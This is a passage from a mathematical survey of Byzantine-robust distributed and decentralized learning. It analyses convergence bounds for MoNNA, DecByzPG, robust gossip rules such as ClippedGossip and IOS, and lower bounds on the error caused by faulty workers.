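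The derivation of λ also drops a factor of 2 when it replaces an average over pairs of workers with V. Restoring the factor raises c₃ from 134 to 180 for one faulty worker in a hundred, and from 3.3 × 10⁷ to 5.7 × 10⁷ at n = 11f.

Most of the 180 comes from the way the proof combines its inequalities. A simpler calculation uses √V, which obeys the triangle inequality. Let η be very small and β close to 1, but keep 1 − β much larger than ηL, so that noise and lag both nearly vanish. The momentums then have a root-mean-square spread of at most about ζ. If r is the root-mean-square parameter spread after agreement, then

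r ≤ √α (r + ηζ), so r + ηζ ≤ ηζ/(1 − √α).

Agreement shifts the average by at most √λ times this. Dividing by η and squaring shows that, in a long enough run, the average squared gradient approaches at most

λζ²/(1 − √α)².

With the corrected λ, this is 0.39ζ² for one fault in a hundred, which is close to LEARN's limit. So MoNNA's published constant greatly overstates the error when faults are rare. At n = 11f, the simpler calculation still gives about 50,000ζ² because the guaranteed α is very close to 1.

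### Up to a fifth of the workers

With more agreement rounds per iteration, MoNNA tolerates any f below n/5. The proof first uses the contraction factor 3f/(n − 2f) for the largest distance, which is below 1 when n > 5f, and then converts the result to V. The conversion introduces a factor of order h, so the number of rounds has to grow with log n. For n = (5 + s)f, it is

⌈log(8h) / (2 log((3 + s)/3))⌉ + 1.

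This gives α = 2f/(n − f), but λ = ((3 + s)/s)² (8f)²/(n − f) is of order f²/n instead of f/n. The bound on the squared gradient becomes

O((1 + f)σ/√(nT) + (f²/n)ζ²).

If a fixed share of the workers is faulty, the ζ² term now grows with the size of the system.

In moderately large systems, extra rounds improve the guarantee even where one round is allowed. With 110 workers and ten faults, five rounds reduce α from 0.988 to 0.2 and c₃ from 3.3 × 10⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁵. When n is close to 5f, the method needs an impractical number of rounds. With 101 workers and 20 faults, it needs 197 per iteration. In one experiment, Farhadkhani and colleagues use a single round with 26 workers and five faults, although the formula requires 41.

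### Variance reduction

Variance reduction also reuses old gradients, but it corrects them for the change in the model's parameters. Suppose a worker has a good estimate of the gradient at θₜ₋₁. It can draw a few new samples, compute the gradient at both θₜ and θₜ₋₁ from those samples, and add the difference to the old estimate. If the two parameter vectors are close together, most of the sampling noise cancels in the difference.

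*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* combines this idea with averaging agreement in an algorithm called DecByzPG. It applies to reinforcement learning, in which a worker (here called an agent) learns a policy for choosing actions from the rewards it receives. A sample is a trajectory, meaning one recorded sequence of situations and actions. All agents maximise the same expected reward J, so they step in the direction of the gradient. Each iteration goes as follows:

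1. The agents use shared randomness to decide whether this is a large-batch iteration, which happens with probability p.
2. In a large-batch iteration, each agent estimates the gradient from b new trajectories. Otherwise it uses a small batch to correct its previous effective gradient, (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)/η.
3. The agents exchange these estimates, and each agent applies a robust aggregation rule and takes a step.
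4. They run averaging agreement on the resulting parameters.

Changing the policy changes which trajectories are likely, so in step 2 the agents have to reweight trajectories drawn under the new policy before using them to estimate the gradient at the old parameters.

If agreement halves the parameter spread κ times in each iteration, the expected squared gradient is at most of order

1/(ηT) + (σ²/b)(f + 1)/n + 2⁻ᵏ, with k = κ.

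The middle term does not shrink with T, so b must be chosen for the target accuracy from the start. But with p = 1/b, large batches are so rare that they add only about one trajectory per iteration on average, so the average batch size stays constant however small the target is.

To bring the squared gradient down to ε, each agent needs a number of trajectories of order

(f/n)^(3/2)/ε² + (f/n)^(1/2)/(nε²) + (f/n)^(1/2)/(n^(1/2)ε^(3/2)) + 1/(nε^(3/2)).

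Without faults, only the last term remains, and halving ε takes about 2.8 times as much data. If a fixed share of the agents is faulty, the first term dominates for small ε and the factor is 4, as for MoNNA. The first term is still smaller, at about √(f/n) times MoNNA's (1 + f)/(nε²), ignoring constants. The method probably loses speed because the previous effective gradient includes whatever the faulty agents did to it. Their influence stays in the estimates until the next large batch, on average b iterations away, and the theorem requires a correspondingly small learning rate.

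The proof of the bound on the parameter spread has a gap. To avoid a factor of h, the proof ignores a small share of honest agents whose aggregated gradients are unusually far from the average, and uses a Chernoff bound to show that there are rarely too many such agents. The Chernoff bound assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but all the agents aggregate mostly the same vectors, so one unlucky sample can affect all of them.

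A direct argument removes the factor of h without ignoring any honest agent if the aggregation rule's error bound holds for every set of inputs, not just on average. All honest agents' results then lie within the same distance of the honest average, so no two are more than twice that distance apart.

DecByzPG needs a synchronous network, fewer than a quarter of the agents faulty, and identical environments for all agents. MoNNA works with asynchronous messages and different data at each worker. However, DecByzPG allows the set of faulty agents to change from one iteration to the next, as long as faults do not corrupt an agent's stored parameters.

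## How much error can no algorithm remove?

Even after unlimited training, LEARN may stop at a gradient of length CK, and MoNNA's bound still has a term proportional to ζ². No algorithm can lower these limits to zero, because honest workers with unusual data can send exactly the messages attackers would send.

### Two explanations for the same numbers

Suppose n workers each send one number to a trusted server, and n − f of them send 0 while the other f send 1. The server knows that n − f workers are honest, but not which ones.

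- If all the workers that sent 0 are honest, the honest average is 0 and the honest spread is 0.
- If the f workers that sent 1 are honest, along with n − 2f of those that sent 0, the honest average is f/(n − f) and the spread is 1.

An averaging rule with constant C may be wrong by at most C times the spread. When the spread is 0, it has to output exactly 0. The server receives the same numbers either way, so it also outputs 0 when the honest average is f/(n − f). Therefore

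C ≥ f/(n − f),

as Farhadkhani and colleagues prove in their paper on momentum with a trusted server. For n = 100 and f = 10, the bound is 0.11. A trimmed mean achieves this value exactly if there is only one parameter. For longer vectors, one application of MDA stays within twice the bound.

This example relies on the case where the spread is 0. If the server only had to keep its error below a fixed limit, it could output the midpoint of the two possible averages and halve the worst error. Suppose instead that n − 2f workers send 0, f send 1 and f send −1, and that either the workers at 1 or those at −1 are faulty. The honest average is −f/(n − f) or f/(n − f), and the spread is 1 in both cases. Any output is at least f/(n − f) away from one of these averages, so knowing the spread in advance does not help.

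### A good learner also solves agreement

A training algorithm might seem able to avoid this limit by not averaging vectors at all. El-Mhamdi and colleagues rule this out by showing how to use any learning algorithm as an agreement procedure. A worker that holds the vector x⁽ʲ⁾ takes

ℒ⁽ʲ⁾(θ) = ‖θ − x⁽ʲ⁾‖²

as its loss. The workers then train with some accuracy target δ, and each outputs its final parameters.

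The gradient of this loss is 2(θ − x⁽ʲ⁾). Two workers' gradients therefore differ by 2(x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ʲ⁾) at every θ, which makes K = 2Δ(x), twice the initial spread. The gradient of the average loss at θ̄ is 2(θ̄ − x̄). If the learning algorithm guarantees a root-mean-square gradient of at most (1 + δ)CK, the factors of 2 cancel:

E ‖θ̄ − x̄‖² ≤ (1 + δ)²C²Δ(x)².

Learning also guarantees a final root-mean-square spread of at most δ, so choosing δ ≤ Δ(x)/2ᴺ brings the outputs as close together as agreement requires. The workers have therefore solved averaging agreement with constant (1 + δ)C.

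LEARN provides the opposite reduction, from learning to agreement, with the same C. Together, the two reductions prove that the best achievable constant is the same for both tasks. More data, longer training or a better optimiser cannot lower this constant. The limit also holds for convex losses, since the reduction uses quadratics with exact gradients. But the equivalence covers only worst-case accuracy, not the number of rounds or the amount of data, and particular losses may allow a smaller error.

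The equivalence requires K > 0. If K = 0, all the vectors in the reduction are the same, and δ would have to be 0, which the definition of learning does not allow. The two tasks also differ in difficulty when K = 0, because workers with identical losses, exact gradients and the same starting parameters compute the same steps without exchanging messages, so they can learn no matter how many others are faulty.

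The published reduction also has a small gap, because its δ depends on Δ(x), which the workers do not know. If they know a positive lower bound on the spread, that closes the gap. The lower bound on C still holds, since the example with values −1, 0 and 1 works even if everyone knows that the spread is 1.

### Delays double the bound

In an asynchronous network, a worker has to act after hearing from only q workers, including itself. El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their lower bound on a quasi-unanimity lemma. By this lemma, a worker must output x if q − f of those q workers, including itself, behave like honest workers that hold x. This is because the other f could all be faulty, and every honest worker it has not heard from could also hold x. The honest spread would then be 0, so x would be the only permitted output.

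Let n = 100, f = 10 and q = 90. Of the 90 honest workers, 70 hold 0 and 20 hold 1. The ten faulty workers behave as if they held 0, and the adversary delays all messages from ten of the workers at 1. Each worker at 0 receives messages from 80 workers that seem to hold 0 and ten that hold 1, so it must output 0. The other honest workers must end within 1/2ᴺ of 0. The honest average therefore moves from 20/90 to almost 0. Since C has to be the same for every N, it is at least 20/90, or about 0.22.

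In general, q − 2f honest workers hold 0 and the other h + 2f − q hold 1, which gives

C ≥ (h + 2f − q)/h.

When q = h, the bound is 2f/h, twice the synchronous bound. Half of it comes from honest workers that look faulty and half from honest workers whose messages are late. Waiting for fewer messages makes the bound larger, and with q = 80 it is 0.33.

MDA's constant of 0.69 is about three times the lower bound of 0.22, and RB-TM's sharper bound of 0.38 is 1.7 times the lower bound. With a single parameter there is no gap, because RB-TM then shifts the average by at most 2f/h times the spread. For long vectors, it is unclear whether a better rule or a stronger lower bound would close the gap.

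### How many faulty workers are too many?

When n = 3f, no asynchronous algorithm can achieve averaging agreement with any C. Suppose f honest workers hold 0 and the other f hold 1. The faulty workers behave towards each honest worker as if they held the same value it does, and the adversary delays all messages between the two honest groups. Each honest worker hears from 2f workers that all seem to hold its own value, so it must output that value, and the spread never shrinks. The same attack works with fewer than 3f workers.

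In the published proof, the faulty workers send the same arbitrary value to everyone, and the proof concludes that all honest workers must output it. This conclusion requires assuming that an honest worker's own input might be faulty, which the worker can rule out. The attack above doesn't need that assumption and confirms the threshold.

Signatures do not help in an asynchronous network, because the two honest groups cannot compare messages in time. They make a large difference in a synchronous network, where Lamport and colleagues' signed-message protocol gives all honest workers the same list of n vectors, however many workers are faulty. The honest workers can then all apply the rule that a trusted server would use, which works if n > 2f. With n = 2f, half the workers could hold 0 and half 1, and either half could be the honest one.

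Without signatures, a synchronous network still needs n > 3f. If an algorithm worked for three workers A, B and C, one of them faulty, we could run it on a ring with two copies of each, in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′, where the first three have input 0 and the others have input 1. Any two neighbours then receive the same messages as in a system of three where the third worker is faulty and imitates the rest of the ring. B and C are neighbours with input 0, so they must output 0, and A′ and B′ must likewise output 1. But C and A′ are also neighbours, so their outputs must be close together, which is a contradiction.

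El-Mhamdi and colleagues state that RB-TM needs only n ≥ 2f + 1 in a synchronous network. This is possible only if workers can forward signed messages as proof of what others sent, but the paper's model assumes only that a recipient can identify the sender.

| Setting | Workers needed | C at least | n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, with a trusted server or signatures | n > 2f | f/(n − f) | 0.11 |
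| Synchronous, no server or signatures | n > 3f | f/(n − f) | 0.11 |
| Asynchronous, even with a trusted server or signatures | n > 3f | 2f/(n − f) | 0.22 |

Simple asynchronous exchanges tolerate fewer faults than more elaborate ones. In a canonical round, each worker sends a message, waits for n − f messages from that round and moves on. *Why Canonical Rounds Fail for Optimal Byzantine Resilience* (2025) proves that when n ≤ 5f, no deterministic algorithm built from such rounds can guarantee approximate agreement within any fixed number of rounds. With randomisation, the expected number of rounds is still unbounded. MDA uses canonical rounds, but RB-TM avoids this limit with a more elaborate exchange.

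### Crashes alone can split the training

Non-convex training needs a majority of workers to survive even if faulty workers only crash. Suppose n = 2f and the adversary delays all messages between the two halves of the network. Each half has to finish alone, because the other half may have crashed.

Suppose all workers have the loss (θ² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and +1, and start at its local maximum, θ = 0. Gradient noise pushes each half of the workers off the maximum in a random direction. If the noise is symmetric and fairly small, each half ends near −1 or +1 with equal probability. Half the time, the two halves end near different minima and stay about 2 apart however long they train, even though both have found good models.

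Attiya and Schiller prove that SGD therefore requires n > 2f for some non-convex losses. The requirement is weaker when some workers share memory, because one survivor can represent its whole cluster. For example, six workers without shared memory tolerate two crashes. If four of them share memory, the system tolerates three crashes, because any three survivors include at least one of those four and so represent a majority.

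### The floor in terms of ζ²

The example with values −1, 0 and 1 also gives a lower bound in terms of ζ². Let each worker's loss be ½(θ − x)², where x is its value, so that its gradient is θ − x. A share f/(n − f) of the honest workers then has a gradient that differs by 1 from the others', and

ζ² = f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².

In at least one of the two cases, the squared gradient of the honest average loss is at least f²/(n − f)², which equals

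[f/(n − 2f)] · ζ².

For n = 100 and f = 10, this is 0.125ζ². When f is a small share of n, it is close to (f/n)ζ². *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proves a lower bound of this order and stresses that it does not depend on how many gradients the workers compute or how long they train.

With delays, the same calculation gives a higher floor of 2f/(n − 3f) · ζ², because 2f of the h honest workers can now be outliers. For n = 100 and f = 10, that is 0.29ζ². Both floors grow without limit as n approaches the minimum number of workers a trusted server needs, which is 2f in a synchronous network and 3f in an asynchronous one.

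The trimmed mean reaches these floors exactly, even for long vectors. The earlier argument for RB-TM shows that the squared shift of the average is at most 2f/(n − 3f) times the mean-square spread, the same factor as in the floors. If LEARN uses RB-TM and ever larger batches, the mean-square spread of the gradients falls to at most ζ², so the average squared gradient approaches a value no higher than the floor. The remaining gap for C therefore comes from measuring error against the largest distance between workers.

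With one faulty worker in a hundred, the asynchronous floor is 0.021ζ². MoNNA's published bound of 134ζ² is about 6,500 times that floor. The simpler calculation for long runs gives 0.39ζ², which is less than 20 times the floor.

A weak aggregation rule can raise the error above the floor, whatever optimiser uses its output. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) shows that some rules with robustness constant ρ, which is larger for less accurate rules, leave a gradient of order √(ρf/n) · ζ.

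### When heterogeneity grows with the gradient

Like Ruan and colleagues, *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) lets the heterogeneity bound grow with the gradient, replacing ζ² with G² + B²‖∇ℒ̄(θ)‖². For losses with curvature of at least μ, it proves that the excess loss can be as high as

(1/8μ) · [f/(n − (2 + B²)f)] · G².

The denominator reaches zero when f/n = 1/(2 + B²), so a larger B allows fewer faults, even with a trusted server. With B = 2, f/n must be below 1/6.

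For n = 100 and f = 10, the threshold is B² = 8. In an example at this threshold, 80 workers have a constant loss and therefore zero gradient. Ten have a loss minimized at 0, and the other ten have the same loss shifted so that its minimum is at z. One of these two groups of ten is faulty, so the honest minimum is either 0 or z. If the ten honest workers with non-constant losses have gradient g, the average of all 90 honest gradients is g/9, and the mean squared deviation is 8 times the squared length of that average. The condition therefore holds with G = 0 and B² = 8 however far z is from 0.

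### When is exact recovery possible?

If all honest workers draw from the same distribution, K and ζ² are zero and so are the floors above. HOM-LEARN then reaches any accuracy, but only because it can keep drawing fresh data. With a fixed dataset at each worker, the local averages differ by chance. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) considers workers that estimate the mean of a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions from s data points each. Any method has an error of at least order

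f/(n√s) + √(d/(ns))

with constant probability. The second term is ordinary sampling error. With one parameter, 100 workers, ten faults and 10,000 data points per worker, both terms are 0.001, ignoring constants. The harm from faults is proportional to f/n here instead of √(f/n), probably because Gaussian data rarely produce a large cluster of honest outliers for attackers to imitate.

Workers with different losses can also recover the exact minimum if their losses are redundant enough. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) review the exact condition, 2f-redundancy, in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*. For every group of n − f workers, the total loss must have the same minimisers as the total loss of any n − 2f or more of its members. The quadratic losses with values −1, 0 and 1 violate this, because removing the f outliers from the honest group moves the minimiser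 by f/(n − f).

A server can use this redundancy by searching for a group of n − f workers that satisfies the condition within itself. At least one such group exists, because the honest workers form one. Every such group contains at least n − 2f honest workers, and these alone have the same minimisers as all the honest workers together. Any group the search finds therefore gives the right answer, although the search can take exponential time.

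For example, suppose θ has two entries and worker j measures bⱼ = aⱼ·θ without error, with no two of the vectors aⱼ parallel. Any two workers' measurements determine θ, so the losses (aⱼ·θ − bⱼ)² are 2f-redundant when n ≥ 2f + 2. The honest gradients can differ by any amount at other values of θ, so K is infinite and the limit CK is useless, yet the server can find θ exactly.

Measurement noise breaks exact redundancy, so Liu and colleagues also define a version that allows the minimisers to differ by up to ε. They prove that a deterministic algorithm can achieve an error of at most ε only if this condition holds, and that the condition is sufficient for an error of 2ε. Their results assume a synchronous network and a trusted server, but workers without a server can simulate one if n > 3f. The redundancy condition concerns global minima, which SGD on a neural network may not find even without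 faulty workers.

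## Does the proof survive when workers talk only to their neighbours?

The proof still holds if the links among the honest workers are dense enough. In every design so far, each worker could send its vector to all the others, but in a sparse network, such as sensors with short-range radios, a worker receives vectors only from its neighbours. Training still needs an agreement step that shrinks the spread of the honest workers' vectors and barely shifts their average, but both bounds now depend on how the network is connected. The positions of the faulty workers also matter, because one with many neighbours can send each of them a different vector.

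### Gossip averaging

Without faults, workers can agree by gossip averaging. In each round, worker i replaces its vector by a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' vectors:

xᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The weights each worker gives are non-negative, add up to 1, and are zero for workers it has no link to. If the weights given to each worker also add up to 1, the weight matrix is doubly stochastic. Each old vector then has total weight 1 in the sum of the new ones, so the average does not change.

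Giving equal weight to every value a worker holds does not guarantee that the workers' overall average is preserved. Suppose A, B and C form a line with B in the middle, and each worker averages its own value with those of its neighbours. B's value gets weight 1/2 at A, 1/3 at B and 1/2 at C, a total of 4/3. If B starts with 7 and the others with 0, repeated averaging makes all three converge to 3, although their initial average was 7/3.

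Metropolis–Hastings weights solve the problem using local information. Neighbouring workers i and j, which have dᵢ and dⱼ neighbours, give each other weight 1/(max(dᵢ, dⱼ) + 1), and each worker keeps the remaining weight for itself. A faulty worker can lie about its number of neighbours, but it can't get a weight above 1/(dᵢ + 1) from worker i.

The speed of gossip depends on the spectral gap γ. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, define it for the graph of honest workers: one round multiplies their root-mean-square distance from the average by at most 1 − γ. The gap is 0 if the graph is disconnected and 1 if every worker averages all the vectors equally. In a ring where each worker gives weight 1/3 to itself and to each neighbour,

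1 − γ = 1/3 + (2/3) cos(2π/h).

With ten workers, γ is 0.127 and six rounds halve the distance. With a hundred, γ is 0.0013 and halving takes 527 rounds.

### What filtering does to the weights

A robust filter makes the averaging weights depend on the data. Suppose worker A gives worker B's value a weight of 1/4, but B discards A's value as an outlier. A then moves a quarter of the way towards B with no matching move by B, so the average of the honest workers' values shifts even if no worker is faulty.

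Filtering can also prevent agreement altogether. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) gives an example with six honest workers in two groups of three. Each worker is linked to the other two members of its group and to two members of the other group. Workers in one group hold the value 0, and workers in the other hold 1. Counting its own, each worker has three values from its group and two from the other, so the median is the value it already holds and no worker's value ever changes.

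Unequal weights also change what the workers learn. For quadratic losses, Wu and colleagues show that training minimises Σⱼ pⱼℒ⁽ʲ⁾, where pⱼ is worker j's long-run weight under repeated averaging. In the line of three workers, if each worker weights itself and its neighbours equally, B's loss counts for 3/7 and the other two for 2/7 each, no matter how much data the workers have or how many rounds they run.

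### Trimming the neighbours' values

The oldest approach applies trimming to each neighbourhood. It assumes that every honest worker has at most f faulty neighbours. In each coordinate, a worker discards the f largest received values above its own and the f smallest below it, or all the values on a side that has fewer than f. It then averages its own value with those that remain, giving each a weight of at least some ω > 0. As in an all-to-all network, the result stays within the range of the honest workers' values.

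Shrinking that range requires a condition on the graph. A graph is r-robust if, for any two disjoint, non-empty groups of workers, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. *On the Geometric Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization Algorithms* (Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram, 2023) requires (2f + 1)-robustness for trimming. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) had already given the exact condition for iterative algorithms when at most f workers in total are faulty. The graph that remains after removing any possible set of faulty workers must be (f + 1)-robust.

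To see why this is enough, let D be the honest range in one coordinate. Put the workers above its midpoint in one group and those below it in another. Some worker in one group has at least f + 1 honest neighbours outside the group. It can discard only f values on that side, so it keeps at least one and moves towards it by at least a fraction ω of the distance. Repeating the argument with thresholds closer and closer to the ends of the range empties one of the groups within h rounds. The range is then at most

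(1 − ωʰ/2) D.

This proves convergence, but the guaranteed rate is too slow to be useful. For ten honest workers and ω = 1/5, the bound ensures only that the range halves within about 135 million rounds.

The proof bounds the shift in the honest workers' average using only the range of their vectors. The average stays in the box around their initial vectors, so it can move by at most √(h − 1) times the initial spread. But trimming can change the average even when no worker is faulty, and the effective weights can favour some workers' losses throughout training.

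Sundaram and Gharesifard (2018) combined trimming with gradient steps for models with one parameter. They proved that the workers approach the interval spanned by the minimisers of the honest losses, but not the minimiser of the average loss. BRIDGE, a family of algorithms by Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2022), extends the method to vectors. Each worker filters its neighbours' models and then takes a gradient step. Some worker must still be able to reach all the others after the faulty workers and up to f more incoming links at each honest worker are removed. For strongly convex losses and a decreasing learning rate, the trimmed-mean version converges to the minimiser with high probability, but only if all workers draw data from the same distribution. Unequal weights then do little harm, because the honest losses are nearly the same.

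### Geometric convergence, but only to a neighbourhood

Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram prove that, when workers hold different data, trimming with a constant learning rate converges geometrically to within a certain distance of the optimum. Let every honest loss be L-smooth and μ-strongly convex, and let c be the centre of a ball of radius r that contains all their minimisers.

If filtering multiplies the largest squared distance from c by at most g, and the learning rate η is at most 1/L, one iteration changes the largest distance D from

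D to at most √(g(1 − ημ)) · D + √(ηL) · r.

The first term comes from strong convexity. The second arises because each worker steps towards its own minimiser, which may be up to r from c. When the first factor is below 1, the distance falls geometrically to

R = √(ηL) · r / (1 − √(g(1 − ημ))).

The second term never disappears, so the workers are only guaranteed to come within R of c. The optimum of the average loss also lies within R of c, so they end at most 2R from it. A smaller learning rate does not help, because for g = 1, R grows like 1/√η as η falls. A better proof could shrink this neighbourhood but not remove it, because no algorithm can identify which losses belong to honest workers.

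For coordinate-wise trimming, g equals the number of parameters d, since each coordinate can be as far from c as the farthest honest vector. The theorem then requires L/μ < d/(d − 1), which is 2 for two parameters and about 1.000001 for a million. The latter bound in effect requires losses that curve equally in all directions. When there are fewer honest workers than parameters, bounding each coordinate's largest squared distance by the sum over workers replaces d with the number of honest workers h, but with 20 honest workers L/μ must still be below 1.053.

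The bound also does not show that communication helps. With one parameter and L/μ = 10, R is at least 19.5r, but a worker that ignored its neighbours would end at its own minimiser, within r of c. He et al. raise the same objection to earlier work on trimming.

### Clipping the differences

ClippedGossip, the algorithm of He and colleagues, keeps every neighbour's vector but limits its influence. Worker i computes

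xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ),

where clip shortens a difference to length τᵢ if it is longer. Let b be the largest total weight that any honest worker gives to faulty neighbours. The faulty neighbours can then move a worker by at most bτᵢ in a round. If all workers use the same threshold and symmetric weights, and none is faulty, the clipped differences cancel in pairs, so the average does not change.

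A higher clipping threshold τᵢ preserves more of the useful differences between honest workers but lets attackers move worker i further. Let b be the attackers' total weight and Sᵢ the weighted sum of ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² over the honest neighbours. Clipping shortens a difference of length z by at most z²/τᵢ, so the total error is at most bτᵢ + Sᵢ/τᵢ. Setting τᵢ = √(Sᵢ/b) minimizes this bound, giving 2√(bSᵢ). Halving that threshold and using the sharper inequality z − τᵢ ≤ z²/(4τᵢ) lowers the bound to √(bSᵢ).

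Workers cannot compute either threshold, because Sᵢ depends on which neighbours are honest. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, therefore call such a threshold an oracle. They also point out that the theory doesn't support the practical rule that He and colleagues use in experiments.

For the mean-square spread V, He and colleagues prove that one round with a suitable threshold satisfies

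(1/h) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(new) − x̄(old)‖² ≤ (1 − γ + c√b)² V

and shifts the average by a squared distance of at most c²bV. The first bound adds the filtering error to the result of plain gossip by the triangle inequality. With the threshold √(Sᵢ/b), the calculation above gives c = 4, because the average of the Sᵢ is at most 4V. The spread is therefore sure to shrink if b < γ²/16. In the ring of ten, this means less than 0.1% of a worker's weight, so a single faulty neighbour with an ordinary weight is far too much.

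Some dependence on connectivity is unavoidable. An example from He and colleagues has two groups of m honest workers, A and B, with every pair linked inside each group but only one link between the groups. One faulty worker has a link to each group. Every worker in A holds 0. In the first case, B's workers also hold 0, and the faulty worker pretends to A that it links to a group holding 1. In the second, B's workers hold 1, and the faulty worker pretends to link to a group holding 0. A's workers cannot distinguish the two cases, but the honest average is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Their estimate must therefore be wrong by at least 1/4 in one case, even though the faulty worker has only two of roughly m² links.

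Workers also use local momentum during training, as in MoNNA. He and colleagues prove that if b is at most of order γ², the average squared gradient falls to order bζ²/γ² plus any chosen ε. The first term is zero when there are no faults. The factor 1/γ² is 1 when every worker hears from all the others equally, and about 62 in the ring of ten.

### Iterative outlier scissor

Wu and colleagues remove whole vectors instead of shortening differences. Their iterative outlier scissor (IOS) starts from doubly stochastic weights for the whole network. Suppose worker i expects at most fᵢ faulty neighbours. In each round it does the following:

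1. It computes the weighted average of all the vectors it holds.
2. It discards the vector farthest from that average, but never its own.
3. It repeats these two steps until it has discarded fᵢ vectors.
4. It moves to the weighted average of the rest.

The proof handles the changing weights by comparing the result with a fixed, virtual weight matrix that covers only honest workers. In this matrix, honest workers give each other their original weights, and each adds its faulty neighbours' weights to the weight it gives itself. Since the original weights are symmetric, the virtual matrix is doubly stochastic, whatever the filter discards.

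A constant κ measures how far the real output can be from this virtual average:

‖output of worker i − Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ‖ ≤ κ · max ‖xⱼ − Σₖ wᵢₖxₖ‖,

where j runs over worker i and its honest neighbours. Wu and colleagues call κ the contraction constant, although it measures an error and not how fast the spread shrinks. If the fᵢ largest weights that any worker gives to its neighbours add up to at most u < 1/3, then κ ≤ 12u/(1 − 3u).

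Two bounds follow. One round multiplies the mean-square spread by at most

1 − λ + 8κ√h, where λ = 1 − (1 − γ)²,

and shifts the average by at most (χ + 2κ√h)√V. Here χ² is the mean squared amount by which the columns of the virtual matrix miss a total of 1. It is zero for IOS and 1/18 for the line of three workers with equal weights. The factor √h again comes from converting between the largest distance and the mean-square spread.

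If κ < λ/(8√h), the spread stays bounded by a multiple of the squared learning rate. With ω = λ − 8κ√h, the average squared gradient in a long run is at most of order

κ²h · (1 + 12(1 − ω)/ω³) · (σ² + K²).

If a filter's virtual matrix is not doubly stochastic, κ²h becomes κ²h + χ². The noise σ² remains because the algorithm does not use momentum. Wu and colleagues suggest adding momentum or variance reduction to remove this noise.

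The explicit condition is extremely strict. Combining the limits on κ and u gives

u < λ/(96√h + 3λ).

In a complete network, one faulty worker has weight 1/(h + 1), so the theorem covers a single fault only if there are more than about 9,200 honest workers. As the network grows, the permitted share of faulty workers falls like 1/√h. These limits probably come from the proof rather than the algorithm.

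### A threshold in terms of connectivity

Gaucher and colleagues get a much better condition by measuring progress and error with the same quantity. For the honest workers' graph, let

Q = Σ wᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², over all links between honest workers.

The algebraic connectivity μ₂ is the largest number for which Q ≥ μ₂hV always holds, and μₘₐₓ is the smallest number for which Q ≤ μₘₐₓhV always holds. Both are eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of faulty neighbours, and a complete graph of h workers has μ₂ = h.

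In their framework, worker i combines the differences xᵢ − xⱼ with a robust rule F and moves by −s times the result, where s is at most 1/μₘₐₓ. The rule must stay close to the sum over honest neighbours:

‖F − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² ≤ ρb Σⱼ wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖².

Summed over the honest workers, the squared errors are at most 2ρbQ. Plain gossip would reduce hV by at least sQ, and the errors can undo at most s · 2ρbQ/μ₂ of this. Since Q is at least μ₂hV, the new mean-square spread is at most

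[1 − s(μ₂ − 2ρb)] V.

The errors also shift the average by a squared distance of at most 2ρbsV. So the spread shrinks whenever 2ρb < μ₂.

The proof for ClippedGossip needs b to be of order γ² because it combines the largest possible filtering error with the slowest possible gossip. These cannot occur together, since gossip is slow when neighbours hold similar vectors, and then both Q and the filtering error are small.

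ClippedGossip with its oracle threshold has ρ = 4. Gaucher and colleagues define a rule that workers can compute, with the threshold set so that differences with a total weight of 2b are at least that long. With unit weights, the threshold is the length of the 2b-th largest difference. This rule has ρ = 2, so it works if 4b < μ₂. If a worker must also act before hearing from neighbours with total weight b, ρ at most doubles.

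When 2b ≥ μ₂, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on b and μ₂. The proof uses three groups of m workers, one of which is faulty. Each worker is linked to everyone in its own group and to k workers in each of the other two. The two honest groups hold different vectors, and the faulty workers send each honest group that group's own vector. Neither honest group can rule out that the other is the faulty one, so neither can move, as in the attack for n = 3f. In this graph, b = k and μ₂ = 2k. With m = 100 and k = 1, each honest worker has 100 honest neighbours and only one faulty one.

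The next table applies the conditions to two networks with unit weights. In the second network, 100 honest workers form two groups of 50, and each worker has links to everyone in the other group but to no one in its own. This network's μ₂ is 50.

| Method | Sufficient condition | Complete network | Faulty neighbours allowed per worker, two groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | honest graph is (b + 1)-robust | n > 3f | 24 |
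| ClippedGossip, oracle threshold | 8b < μ₂ | n > 9f | 6 |
| IOS | u < λ/(96√h + 3λ) | f below about n/(96√h) | 0 |
| Clipping at the 2b-th largest difference | 4b < μ₂ | n > 5f | 12 |
| Limit for guarantees based on b and μ₂ | 2b < μ₂ | n > 3f | 24 |

Trimming tolerates the most faults, but its guarantee on the shift is much weaker. Very sparse networks do not meet the spectral conditions even with one faulty neighbour per worker. A ring of ten workers has μ₂ = 0.38, and a hypercube has μ₂ = 2 however many workers it contains. Gaucher and colleagues note that not meeting the conditions does not prove that every such network fails, since a different measure of the graph might give some of them a better guarantee.

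### The error that remains in training

The two bounds for robust gossip make it an (α, λ)-reduction, so Gaucher and colleagues can use MoNNA's convergence theorem. Let δ = 2ρb/μ₂, and let γ now be μ₂/μₘₐₓ. With s = 1/μₘₐₓ, one round has α = 1 − γ(1 − δ) and λ = γδ.

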